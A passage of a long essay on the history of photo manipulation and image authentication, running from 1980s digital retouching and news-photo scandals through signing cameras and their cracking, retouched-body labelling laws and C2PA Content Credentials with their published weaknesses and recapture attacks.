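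They gave the ball motion blur, as a camera would have recorded it. Details like this support an objection to Prince in *The ILM version*, an article in *Film History*. It argues that digital effects imitate photography more than they imitate the world. In particular, it argues, they imitate the look of 1970s cinematography, which the effects company Industrial Light & Magic matched for *Star Wars* and then turned into a house style. A shot of a chateau in *True Lies* also fits this objection. It combines a Rhode Island mansion, water from Nevada and painted Alps, all brighter than any single exposure could have made them. An effects supervisor told Prince that most viewers probably did not notice.

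If the objection is right, a forger has to match the kind of recording people expect, which may be of poor quality. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and editor, observed in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything* (2008) that shaky, casual video is the most believable, partly because shaky pictures are hard to retouch. A studio had just paid to imitate amateur camcorder footage in the monster film *Cloverfield* (2008).

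### The pyramids and the flying saucers

Magazines had begun altering photographs digitally before either film. To fit a horizontal photograph of a camel train at Giza onto its vertical February 1982 cover, *National Geographic* moved two pyramids closer together. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, the magazine did not tell its readers, and perhaps nobody would have noticed if the photographer, Gordon Gahan, had not complained.

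According to the Bronx Documentary Center, the editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the cover in 1984 by telling Fred Ritchin of *The New York Times* that it merely established a new point of view, as if the photographer had moved a few feet to one side. This defence is weak because the pyramids were so far away that moving a few feet would hardly have changed the gap between them, and Gahan had not taken a photograph from that position.

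The following year the *Whole Earth Review* put flying saucers over San Francisco on its cover. Inside, in "Digital Retouching" (1985), Brand, Kelly and Kinney explained that the saucers were made of old dinner plates and parts from model kits. Combining the photographs took six hours on a machine that cost more than a million dollars. The article was subtitled "The end of photography as evidence of anything" and opened with an imaginary lawyer arguing that no court could admit a photograph again, because nobody could prove that it wasn't a fake.

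Its three authors made different predictions. Kelly thought that a hundred years of reliable photographs had been an anomaly, and that people would have to treat pictures like text: "You can't trust the medium; you can only trust the source". He also expected publishers to advertise their photographs as "unaltered", much as grocers advertise organic apple juice, with no way for the buyer to check. Jay Kinney feared that people might become too exhausted to keep separating image from reality, which would give the advantage to whoever had the most powerful transmitters. Stewart Brand bet that within a year *National Geographic* would have to promise in print to stop editing the content of its pictures.

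Newspaper people were just as pessimistic. In Lasica's *Photographs that lie* (1989), the director of photography at *The Sacramento Bee* warns that the photograph as a record of fact "may no longer exist in three or four years". Digital retouching machines then cost between $300,000 and $2 million, but similar software was reaching personal computers that cost $8,000. *The Orange County Register*, which won a Pulitzer Prize for its coverage of the 1984 Olympics, had already changed the sky in all its outdoor photographs of the Games to a smog-free blue.

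The most careful version of the argument is in *Intention and Artifice*, a chapter of William J. Mitchell's book *The Reconfigured Eye* (Mitchell, 1994). Mitchell explains that exact copying, the great advantage of digital pictures, also makes them hard to authenticate. A photographer accused of faking could produce the negative, a unique object that an examiner could inspect for tampering. A digital file differs from its copies only in the recorded date, which anyone can change. He concludes that image files "leave no trail".

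Ritchin, a former picture editor of *The New York Times Magazine*, saw the pyramid cover as the start of photography's digital era. The biographical note to his essay *The Post-Photographic Challenge* lists three books on the subject, including the first, *In Our Own Image: The Coming Revolution in Photography* (1990), and *After Photography* (2008).

### What came true

The predictions about equipment were right. Kelly wrote in 2008 that any child could now retouch photographs better than the million-dollar machine could. He also thought his larger prediction had come true, and that a still image was "no proof of anything". He believed video had replaced it as the accepted evidence of truth but was about to lose that role too, because an amateur with a cheap camera and ordinary software had just made a video showing the Death Star over San Francisco.

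He went too far about still images. Four years earlier, digital snapshots of American guards abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had caused a worldwide scandal and helped to convict several of the guards. Courts continued to admit photographs that a witness could vouch for, contrary to the imaginary lawyer's advice. Newspapers and crime laboratories largely stopped using film, as Dominic Lopes points out in the passage on professional norms that Habgood-Coote quotes. They would have kept using it if Mitchell's point about negatives had decided the matter.

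In one of two cases that Mitchell himself describes, American fighters shot down two Libyan planes in January 1989, and the United States showed the United Nations blurred photographs as proof that the planes had carried missiles. Libya's ambassador replied that the pictures were fabricated, "directed in the Hollywood manner". If the planes were armed, he was claiming the liar's dividend. He did not need to show that anyone had altered the photographs. Even so, the Americans still thought photographs were the best evidence to present.

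In 1991 a photograph appeared that seemed to show three American airmen still captive in South-East Asia. Some experts thought that one man's head was out of proportion, but the men's families insisted that the picture was real. The Pentagon settled the question by finding the original, a 1923 photograph of three Soviet farmers that a magazine had reprinted in 1989. Somebody had added moustaches and replaced a banner about collective farming. Provenance proved more useful here than expert scrutiny of the image, although the investigators were lucky to find the source.

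Raw files later gave photographers something close to a negative again. Many digital cameras can save these files, which hold the data from the sensor before any processing. Goldberg (2016), then the editor of *National Geographic*, writes in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* that the magazine requires them from photographers on assignment. If there is no raw file, the editors ask detailed questions and sometimes reject the picture. Even so, in 2010 the magazine published a reader's photograph that it later learned was doctored.

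Goldberg also wrote that the anger over the pyramids was deserved and that altering a photo is never acceptable. By 1989 the magazine's associate art director had told Lasica that the magazine would never again move one of the Seven Wonders of the World. Brand correctly predicted the direction of change, though perhaps not its timing.

### Repeated faces and repeated smoke

News organisations wrote rules for the new equipment early on. When the Associated Press (AP) began processing its pictures digitally in 1990, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, issued a memorandum that Nieman Reports reprints in full. He told staff never to change the content of a photograph. They could crop, adjust tone, and lighten or darken areas as they had in the darkroom, but could retouch only scratches and dust. Captions had to mention any abnormal colour. Other papers acted after an embarrassment. The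 *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey banned electronic tampering with news photos after an editor removed a man from one and filled the gap with a copied piece of wall.

Photographers therefore knew the rule well by March 2003, when Brian Walski of the *Los Angeles Times* photographed a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians near Basra. Walski combined two frames, one in which the soldier's gesture was better and another in which a man carrying a child was better placed, and the paper printed the result on its front page. An employee of the *Hartford Courant*, which had the same owner and had also used the picture, noticed that some of the civilians in the background appeared twice. Walski admitted what he had done, and the *Times* dismissed him.

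Both frames were genuine. Walski had taken them moments apart, and the soldier, the man and the child had all been there. He lost his job for presenting two exposures as one, even though the composite misrepresented little about the scene.

In August 2006 the news agency Reuters distributed a picture of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air raid, taken by Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer. Bloggers pointed out that the same puffs of smoke were repeated in it. Reuters withdrew the picture, then found that Hajj had also added flares to a photograph of an Israeli fighter jet. It stopped working with him and removed all 920 of his pictures from its database. Hajj said he had only been trying to remove dust marks, which is one of the few repairs the AP's rule allows.

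Repetition within the image exposed both pictures. Brand had explained in 1985 that cloning, the copying of one part of a picture over another, adds redundancy. Outsiders caught both fakes using only the published image, after the photographers' own editors had failed to catch them before publication. These cases show that news organisations punished the fakes they learned about, but not how many they missed, because a more careful forger would have left no duplicates.

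After the Hajj affair, Reuters required its most senior pictures editor on duty to review every photograph of the Middle East conflict before release. In 2015 it told freelances to stop sending pictures processed from raw files and to send only JPEGs saved by the camera. *National Geographic* was asking for raw files in the same period. Both policies serve the same purpose, but the magazine had time to compare a finished picture with the sensor data, while an agency on tight deadlines could only limit the photographer's opportunities to change it.

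Kelly's forecast about "organic" photographs also came true, but in a case where the assurance was false. In July 2009 *The New York Times Magazine* published Edgar Martins's pictures of abandoned building projects and told readers that he worked "without digital manipulation". Wordyard's *Images are not a representation of reality* (2009) records that the blogger's wife asked whether they were computer-generated. Within days the paper had taken the pictures off its website and admitted in an editor's note that most of them were digitally manipulated. The magazine had apparently based its assurance on the photographer's word alone.

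### Trust in photographs and trust in the news

Ken Kobre, who taught photojournalism in San Francisco, told Lasica in 1989 that digital manipulation would gradually make viewers doubt all pictures. A good test of this would be a survey that had asked the public the same question about news photographs every few years since the 1980s, but none seems to exist.

Long-running polls show a steep decline in trust in the news in general. Gallup asks Americans how far they trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In 1976, 72 per cent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and in 2016 only 32 per cent did. This decline is weak evidence that Photoshop reduced trust, because the question does not mention pictures and the answers depend heavily on politics. Among Republicans, the figure fell from 32 per cent in 2015 to 14 per cent in 2016, during a presidential election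 campaign and with little change in photo-editing software. Among Democrats, it was 51 per cent in 2016.

A reader can distrust a newspaper and still trust its photographs. He may accept that a picture of a half-empty rally is genuine but suspect the editor of choosing it to embarrass the candidate. A poll about "the media" counts him as distrustful, even though he believes the photographs are genuine.

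## Signing cameras and labels on retouched photographs, 1993 to 2023

In *The trustworthy digital camera* (1993), Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed that cameras should sign their pictures, and he designed one to do so. A year later, William J. Mitchell wrote that digital image files leave no trail. Friedman's design was meant to give them one, and Canon and Nikon later sold systems with the same purpose. Israel, France and Norway tried a much simpler measure, a written notice on advertisements that show retouched bodies. Both the signatures and the notices were authenticity signals, so they are closer precedents for today's measures than any film trick.

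### How a camera signs a picture

Friedman's camera would save two files for every picture, the ordinary image and a much smaller file called a digital signature. Anyone could use the signature to check whether the image had changed.

To make the signature, the camera first computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the image file. In Friedman's simple example, a computer cuts the file into pieces of equal length and combines them bit by bit, writing 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. Suppose a file consists of the pieces 1010, 0110 and 0011. The first two combine to 1100, and adding the third gives a hash of 1111. If someone changes the first bit of the file, the hash becomes 0111, which reveals the change.

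This hash is too simple to stop a forger. If he changes the first bit of both the first and second pieces, the two changes cancel out and the hash is 1111 again. Friedman noted that more secure methods existed. In a good one, changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to make another meaningful picture with the same hash.

A forger could alter the image and compute a new hash, so the camera locks the original hash with a private key, a number it keeps secret. Anyone can unlock the hash with the matching public key, but they cannot use that key to lock a new one.

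The RSA method, which Nikon later used, works like this with very small numbers. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The camera raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check the signature, a viewer's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the picture's hash. If someone has altered the picture so that its hash is now 5, the hash no longer matches the 4 calculated from the signature.

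The forger needs the private key to sign the altered picture. He could work it out by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use the product of two enormous prime numbers. Friedman thought that finding the two primes might take centuries on the supercomputers of 1993. He also warned that no scheme protects data for ever, and advised manufacturers to strengthen the method with each new model.

Exact copying, which Mitchell saw as an obstacle to authentication, is an advantage here, since every exact copy passes the check.

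### What Friedman foresaw

The scheme depends on keeping the private key secret inside a device that the forger may own. *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*, Friedman's November 1993 patent application, puts the key in a microprocessor whose contents nobody can read once the camera leaves the factory. Each camera would have its own pair of keys, so a thief who extracted one camera's private key could forge only pictures that appeared to come from that camera. If all cameras shared one key, a single theft would make them all obsolete.

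The public key would also be the serial number on the camera body, and the manufacturer would publish a list of all valid keys. A forger could invent a pair of keys and sign a picture with them, but his public key would not be on the list. Friedman also considered the risk of a fake checking program that approved every picture. He suggested getting copies of the software from several sources, or testing it on a picture known to be altered.

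Friedman also worried that a disgruntled employee might steal a key, and he expected the resulting lawsuits to force manufacturers to carry a lot of insurance.

A forger could also get a doctored picture signed without the keys, by photographing a print of it with a genuine camera. To counter this, Friedman proposed a brightly coloured border, included in the signed file, that recorded the date, light level, aperture and focusing distance. A street scene supposedly taken from across the road would look suspicious if the lens had focused at half a metre. The border would also give the location once satellite receivers were small enough to fit in a camera. If anyone tampered with the clock, the date would appear as a row of Xs.

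Two weaknesses remained that later systems also had to deal with. The signature was a separate file, and Friedman left it to the user to keep the two together, so anyone who passed on only the picture removed the evidence of its origin. The check also failed if a single bit had changed. If a newspaper cropped a picture or lightened a face, as the Associated Press's rules allowed, readers could not verify the published version, although the editor could still check the camera's original file.

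The camera was therefore best suited to courts and insurance companies, which could keep the original files. But Friedman also thought it reasonable to expect publishers to authenticate every electronic picture before printing it one day, and he wanted the checking software to be free so that checks would become routine. He did not claim that the camera would make photographs truthful, since people could still mislead with false perspective and captions.

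Three years later, in *An Authenticated Camera*, Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (1996) designed a system to prove that a particular camera had taken a picture at a particular time and place. The camera had to communicate with a base station before and after each series of pictures. Schneier later explained that the design used a hash chain to limit the damage if someone obtained the secret key. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it, so a thief cannot easily insert a new picture into a series already on file.

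### How Canon's and Nikon's systems failed

Canon sold its version as Original Data Security. Its better cameras attached verification data to each picture, and customers checked it with Canon's software and a smart card. In November 2010, Computerworld reported that the system was broken and that the Associated Press was among its users.

Dmitry Sklyarov, an analyst at the Russian security company ElcomSoft, found a way to attach valid Canon verification data to any picture. The company published several fakes that Canon's own kit accepted as originals, including one of an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) said the system was useless.

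Canon's cameras computed a keyed hash, in which the same secret both creates the code and checks it, instead of using a public and a private key. In the second version of the system, this secret was 256 bits long, too long to guess by trying every possibility. But the camera kept the secret in its memory in a form that Sklyarov could recover, and he did this for ten models. Every camera of the same model had the same secret, so one camera was enough to forge pictures from all the others. Friedman had proposed separate keys in 1993 to prevent this.

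Nikon's design was closer to Friedman's. *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* (Schneier, 2011) explains that the camera computed one hash for the image and another for its metadata, such as the date, and signed both using RSA. The checking software needed only the public key. In April 2011 ElcomSoft announced that it had broken this system too. It had extracted the private key from a camera and could then sign anything, without having to solve the mathematical problem behind RSA.

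The two manufacturers' designs were quite different, but both failed because they relied on a secret that a determined owner could extract from the camera. This is a hard problem for any signing camera, because it must be able to use its secret anywhere, often with no connection to the manufacturer, while in the hands of someone who may want to steal it.

The companies did little to fix the problem. ElcomSoft told Computerworld that, about three months before going public, it had tried several times to warn Canon before a senior manager acknowledged the message. Canon's *Information Regarding Original Data Security and Original Data Verification Kits*, an undated notice to American customers, admits that three of its products could mistake retouched images for authentic ones, but offers a support address and no fix. ElcomSoft thought existing cameras could not be fixed. It advised Canon to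 do the calculation in a separate secure chip in future and to stop its cameras from running other people's software.

Nikon disclosed even less, confirming only that other websites had reported a vulnerability, in a statement reproduced in The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* (2011). Customers had paid about $500 for the software, according to Photography Bay. Nikon's American website now lists it among its archived products, and the retailer OpticsPlanet reports that Canon has discontinued the kit that accepted the forged photograph of a Soviet astronaut. Neither page gives a reason, so poor sales may have mattered as much as the forgeries.

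ElcomSoft's chief executive, Vladimir Katalov, asked how anyone could know that others had not been faking pictures this way for years. The question is fair, because forgeries signed with a stolen key pass the same test as genuine pictures and might never be discovered. But ElcomSoft sells forensic software, so it had an interest in making the discovery sound important, and it did not name any forged picture that had fooled a court or a newspaper.

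The break also weakened genuine pictures as evidence, because a defendant could point out that Canon's verification proved nothing. A spokeswoman for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service told Computerworld that if defence lawyers raised such doubts, the court would hear legal argument and decide. Courts could still authenticate a photograph without the signature, for example through testimony from the person who took it.

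Newspaper readers lost almost nothing when attackers bypassed the Canon and Nikon signatures, because they had never been able to see them. Checking a signature required the camera file and the right software, whereas Friedman had wanted checks to be free and routine. The episodes are therefore good evidence that attackers can bypass a signature, but they cannot show whether the public would have paid attention to one.

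Later manufacturers seem to have learned from the error. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes cameras that keep their keys in secure hardware, and in May 2026 Canon (2026) announced a new system for news organisations that follows the C2PA standard. But a forger can still get a camera to sign the wrong picture, even if its key is protected. Heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Adam Horshack did this with a Nikon in 2025, using its multiple-exposure function, and that Nikon had to suspend its C2PA service.

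### Laws on retouched bodies

Unlike a camera's digital signature, a written notice doesn't depend on a secret key that could be stolen, and viewers can read it without software. In the Rapid Shave case of 1965, Chief Justice Warren was confident that advertisers could find a way to tell viewers that a demonstration was simulated. Half a century later, three countries required advertisers to tell viewers when bodies in photographs had been retouched, hoping to reduce eating disorders and the pressure to look thin.

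Israel's parliament passed its law on 19 March 2012, and it took effect at the start of 2013, according to the Center for Israel Education. The law is best known for barring models with a body-mass index below 18.5, but it also requires a clearly written notice on any advertisement digitally altered to make a model look thinner. The rule does not cover foreign publications sold in Israel, according to *New Israeli law bans underweight models in ads* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), so readers there could still see the same kind of retouching without a notice.

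The law firm K&L Gates describes the Israeli penalties as purely civil. The Forward's *Israel Targets Fashion Industry Over Underweight Models* reports a later proposal to let state authorities fine offenders for the first time, which suggests they could not do so before.

French Business Law's *Article L2133-2* requires a commercial photograph of a model to carry the exact words "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) if someone has used software to make the model's figure thinner or fuller. The rule took effect on 1 October 2017 and applies to posters, the press, catalogues, leaflets and online advertising. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the notice must be easy to read and clearly distinct from the advertising message. The fine is €37,500, or up to 30 per cent of what the advertiser spent on the campaign if that is more.

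The French rule applies only to changes made to a model's figure with software. An advertiser can erase her wrinkles without adding a notice, or make her look slimmer with lighting and a flattering pose.

Norway's law is broader. Parliament passed it in June 2021 by 72 votes to 15, and it covers influencers' promotional posts on social media as well as conventional advertisements, as It's Nice That's *Norway passes a law that forces influencers to label their retouched photos* (2021) reports. Offenders can be fined or even imprisoned. Since 1 July 2022, according to guidance from the Norwegian Consumer Authority, advertisers have had to use a standard label whenever retouching or other manipulation changes a body's shape, size or skin.

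The label's wording was difficult to choose. Two of the government's draft designs used "retusjert person" (retouched person), which makes it clear that the person, not the background, has been altered. In its comments on the drafts, Forbrukertilsynet (2022), the same authority under its Norwegian name, preferred "retusjert reklame" (retouched advertising) beside a symbol of a person. This was less precise, but it would also tell viewers that an influencer's post was an advertisement, a disclosure Norwegian law already requires.

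### Who checks the labels

There is little evidence that advertisers obey these laws. The Norwegian trade paper Kom24 reports that the authorities carried out only two inspections in just over three years and punished nobody. The Consumer Authority still thinks the law deters retouching. It may be right, but the lack of penalties could mean either that advertisers obey the law or that the authorities rarely check.

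An inspector cannot easily tell by looking at an advertisement whether the photograph was retouched. *Altered Images*, a 2016 review of research on retouching and beauty ideals, describes an experiment that asked people whether an airbrushed photograph had been altered. More than half missed the changes, and many of those who suspected something could not say what was different. People who believed that manipulation was common did no better. If an advertisement has no label, the photograph may be unretouched, or the advertiser may have retouched it and broken the law. To find out, an inspector would need the original file, which the advertiser holds.

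Some evidence suggests that a labelling law can discourage retouching itself. When the French rule took effect, the photo agency Getty Images stopped accepting stock pictures in which someone had made a model's body thinner or larger. An agency that sells the same picture to many customers has good reason to avoid one that might need a notice in France. Norway's law is meant to reduce the number of retouched bodies as well as inform the public, according to the Consumer Authority's guidance. A proper test of whether such a law reduces retouching would compare the original files from many campaigns before and after it took effect.

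The Norwegian law also has a gap that legislators could hardly have foreseen in 2021. According to Kom24, the authority has concluded that the duty to label does not cover AI-generated people. Advertisers can therefore show an AI-generated woman with an impossible waist without a label, although they must label a photograph in which they have slimmed a real woman's waist.

### Do the labels help viewers?

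Supporters of the laws assumed that retouched pictures make people dissatisfied with their bodies, and that this dissatisfaction contributes to eating disorders and depression. Labels were supposed to prevent this dissatisfaction, since people who knew that software had slimmed a model would presumably stop comparing themselves with her. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*, a 2014 review, classes the labels with public health measures such as warnings on cigarettes.

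Most experiments do not support this hope. Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers pooled the results of earlier experiments in a 2020 meta-analysis and concluded that the labels did not protect viewers' body image. In a typical experiment, researchers show idealised pictures to young women, labelled for some of the women and unlabelled for the rest, and ask them straight afterwards how satisfied they are with their bodies.

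The early results had been more promising. In 2012 Amy Slater and colleagues in Australia showed fashion photographs to 102 female students, and those who saw a warning label reported less dissatisfaction than those who did not. Members of the same group then ran two more experiments, with 120 and 114 students, in which some women saw a general warning and others saw one that specified what had been changed. They found no significant benefit, and among women who habitually compared their looks with other people's, the specific warning increased dissatisfaction.

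These studies are small. With 120 people divided among three conditions, each group has about 40, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only fairly large differences, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. One experiment could easily miss a modest benefit, so the pooled result deserves more weight than any single one.

The labels failed even though people saw them. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements with no label, a general label or one that named particular parts of the body. Women looked at the label area more often and for longer when it contained a label. The researchers also suspected that the specific label drew attention to the parts it named. Some individual recordings showed this, but the groups did not differ in how much they looked at any part of the body. With only 20 women in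 each group, the study leaves that question open. It also took place in a laboratory, where people have little to distract them from the page.

An experiment by Jasmine Fardouly and Elise Holland, published in 2018, helps to distinguish believing a label from benefiting from it. They showed 164 young women attractive photographs of another woman from social media, in some cases with comments in which she admitted how artificial the pictures were. Viewers evidently took in the comments, which made them think less well of the woman, but the comments did not improve their body image or mood.

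### From advertisements to news

This result limits what the body-image experiments can show about labels on news. A woman who sees a retouched photograph of a model may accept that the picture is false and still wish she looked like that. The experiments measured how women felt about their bodies, so a label that failed in them could still correct a false belief about the news. A label on a generated photograph of a flood succeeds if viewers stop believing that the flood happened, however they feel about the picture.

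The experiments show that getting people to notice a label is not enough to change their minds. A platform that reports how many users looked at its AI labels has therefore shown only that the labels are visible.

The body-image experiments are more relevant to pictures that do harm without deceiving anyone, such as pornographic deepfakes and the *Evening Graphic*'s composographs. Even if viewers notice and believe an "AI-generated" label on such a picture, the woman it shows is still humiliated.

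## Content Credentials and their failures, 2019 to 2026

The camera signatures that ElcomSoft broke in 2010 and 2011 were each specific to one manufacturer, and cropping a picture made the check fail. In 2019 two groups set out to build a record that could follow a picture through editing and publication on anyone's equipment. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, mainly for photographers and artists who wanted to claim their work. Microsoft and the BBC founded Project Origin to counter false news. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) recounts that the two efforts came together in 2021 as C2PA, under the Linux Foundation.

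According to *AMP* (2020), a description of an early Microsoft system, distribution networks re-encode a video to suit different screens and connection speeds, and each conversion breaks the original signature. Friedman's 1993 camera design did not solve this problem for broadcasters. To deal with it, the Microsoft system has to track the certificates and reinsert them after every conversion.

By January 2025 C2PA had more than 200 members, and its steering committee included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency issued with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts.

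### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge at ten past two with a camera that supports C2PA, and her newspaper crops the picture before publishing it.

The camera first writes a set of assertions. In C2PA's guidance for developers, an assertion is labelled data that represents a statement somebody makes about the file. One might give the camera model, another the time, and another might state that a camera captured the picture. The camera then computes a hash of the picture and stores it in a further assertion. This binds the record to the file, because without the hash anyone could attach the record to a different picture.

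Next, the camera gathers the assertions into a single claim and signs it with its private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form a manifest, the record of one step in the picture's history. The matching public key is in a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. Validators, the programs that check manifests, come with a list of trusted authorities.

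As an optional step, the camera or its software can also ask a timestamp authority for a signed token, which shows that the signature existed by the date given in the token.

When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph, the file changes, so the camera's hash no longer matches it. The editing program therefore adds a second manifest, which lists the crop, cites the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", and contains a hash of the cropped file. The program signs this manifest with its own key, and the file now carries both manifests.

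A reader's validator recomputes the cropped file's hash, compares it with the one in the newest manifest, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted authority. If someone has painted a car into the water since the newspaper signed the picture, the hashes will differ. But the validator can't compare the cropped picture with the original, which the reader doesn't have, so the reader has to rely on the editing program's own list of changes. If the program had removed a rescue boat and listed only a crop, the check would still succeed.

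A valid result from a Content Credentials check proves that the holder of a trusted key signed the statements about the file and that the protected parts have not changed since, but not that the statements are true.

Some people can now make this check on their phones, because Google Messages gained support for Content Credentials in 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). A user presses and holds a picture, taps "Info" and looks for "How this was made". The app shows the history attached to the file but does not judge whether the picture is real.

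If a picture has no record, a reader can conclude very little. The photographer may have used an ordinary camera or left out the information to protect herself, or the record may have been lost as the picture was passed on. The NSA guidance warns against automatically trusting such pictures less. It adds that the public may come to suspect them anyway once most pictures carry credentials, which would disadvantage anyone with an older camera.

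### A multiple exposure with a valid signature

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that added C2PA signing, still officially a beta feature, to its Z6 III camera. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

The weakness was in the multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a picture already on the memory card with a new one. The camera signed the combination as its own photograph without checking where the stored picture came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* shows Horshack's first example, a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" combined with a completely black frame taken by the camera.

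This is an old in-camera trick. The black frame left the stored graphic intact, just as the dark areas in Méliès's *L'Homme orchestre* left earlier exposures intact. The memory card served the same purpose as the already exposed plate that the prosecution described at William Mumler's hearing.

Later in September Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen. Unlike ElcomSoft, he did not need to extract the private key, because the camera itself applied a genuine signature.

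Nikon could fix this oversight. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse unsigned pictures in this mode, and Horshack suggested that it should not sign multiple exposures at all. The certificates Nikon had already issued were harder to deal with. The company confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the service, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, this only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service. Nikon then told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch.

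Sources differ on when Nikon revoked the certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* has "revokes" in its headline but "will revoke" in its first sentence. Golaszewski and colleagues give November 2025. Nikon could have announced the revocation in September and carried it out in November, but PetaPixel reported soon after the email that Horshack's forgeries already failed if he forced a validator to look for revoked certificates. His own certificate therefore seems to have been invalid by late September. Nikon may have finished revoking the certificates in November, or the November date may be a mistake.

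Revocation works only if validators check for it, and the available tools did not do so by default. Horshack asked the developers of one open-source validator to change this setting, since Nikon had no control over it. A commentator in heise online's *Photo news* thought few forgeries were likely to have circulated, because hardly anyone was using the system yet. He proposed that camera makers test one another's new software for such gaps, even if this delayed their products.

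*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a phone camera app with C2PA's highest security rating could, like Nikon's beta, be made to certify an AI-generated image as authentic.

### Six findings about the standard

Horshack had found a fault in one camera. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive independent analysis of the standard itself. One of the eleven researchers works for the NSA, whose guidance a year earlier had encouraged organisations to prepare for Content Credentials. The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and the programme that certifies C2PA products. They also built a formal model, a mathematical description of the messages that the camera, timestamp authority and validator exchange, to look for points where an attacker could mislead one of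 them.

The team's first finding is that an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection. The camera's signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. When the timestamp was replaced, the validators the team tested displayed the new date without a warning. An honest authority issues timestamps only for the current time, so the main danger is probably that an old picture will look recent. For example, a photograph of a flood two years ago could carry a timestamp from today.

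Revoked certificates are a more serious problem, because they allow outright forgery. C2PA makes checking for them optional, out of concern for privacy. Validators that do check must query an online service about the particular certificate, which can reveal which signer's pictures someone is examining. The team would prefer lists of all revoked certificates, which a validator could download without revealing which one it needed, but the standard forbids these lists.

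Validators also give conflicting results. Adobe's tool accepted the AI image signed by Horshack's Nikon, but another, Verifieddit, rejected it, and neither showed the revocation. In other tests, validators gave different results for whether a picture was AI-generated. A newspaper reader who gets two different answers has no obvious way to decide between them.

The standard allows the signer to leave part of a file out of the hash, so that a photographer can, for example, delete a sensitive location later. Anyone can then change that part without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location there. The researchers replaced it with a false one, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. Someone could have done the same to a genuine, signed photograph of the flooded bridge, changing its recorded location to another country.

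Signed pictures can also become impossible to verify as they age, partly because certificates expire. A picture from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This is a problem for official archives because US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months.

The last finding is that C2PA's certification programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without testing the products or examining their source code. The programme also set no security requirements for validators, which may help explain why certified validators returned different results.

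The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They support this strong conclusion with altered files and results from real validators. Their evidence is weaker on how often such attacks happen, which they did not set out to measure.

Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the team suggested. According to Young and colleagues, version 2.3 also lets a device that signs offline get a certificate showing the device's level of security, and the certification programme now enforces security levels for signing certificates. Validators can use these levels to tell a well-protected camera from a poorly protected one. Version 2.4, published in April, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

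C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study, though its own documents suggest privacy as a partial defence of its choices. C2PA (2025) lists privacy and human rights among the aims of the standard, and a photographer working under a repressive government may have good reason to remove a location. But the researchers propose ways to allow this without leaving the location open to forgery, such as an additional signature for each deletion.

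Most of the six problems can be fixed. Validators could check for revoked certificates, and a new version could tie the timestamp to the signed data. Preventing deception that takes place in front of the lens is much harder.

### A photograph of a screen

If someone uses a C2PA camera to photograph a fake image on a good television, the camera will sign a statement that it captured the picture at that time and that nobody has edited it. Both claims will be true, even though the image on the screen was fake.

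In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) call this a recapture attack. In one demonstration they digitally removed a wallet from a photograph, displayed the result on a television and photographed the screen. The fake can fill the frame or only part of it. A person standing in front of a screen showing a famous place will seem to be there, which is how studios used rear projection in the 1930s.

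To find out whether people could spot such pictures, the researchers showed 43 students 16 photographs. Half were originals and half were photographs of a large, high-quality television. The students knew that some were recaptured and had to say which. They were right 50.15 per cent of the time, almost exactly what guessing would give. The group was small and young, and the study tested only televisions, but people who were not expecting a trick are unlikely to have done better.

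A depth sensor measures the distance to each part of a scene by sending out light and timing its return. Because real scenes also contain flat surfaces, such as walls and floors, a research system called Scoop compares the measured distances with those that a machine-learning model estimates from the picture. If the picture shows a corridor ten metres long but the sensor measures everything at about two metres away, Scoop marks that region for the viewer to examine.

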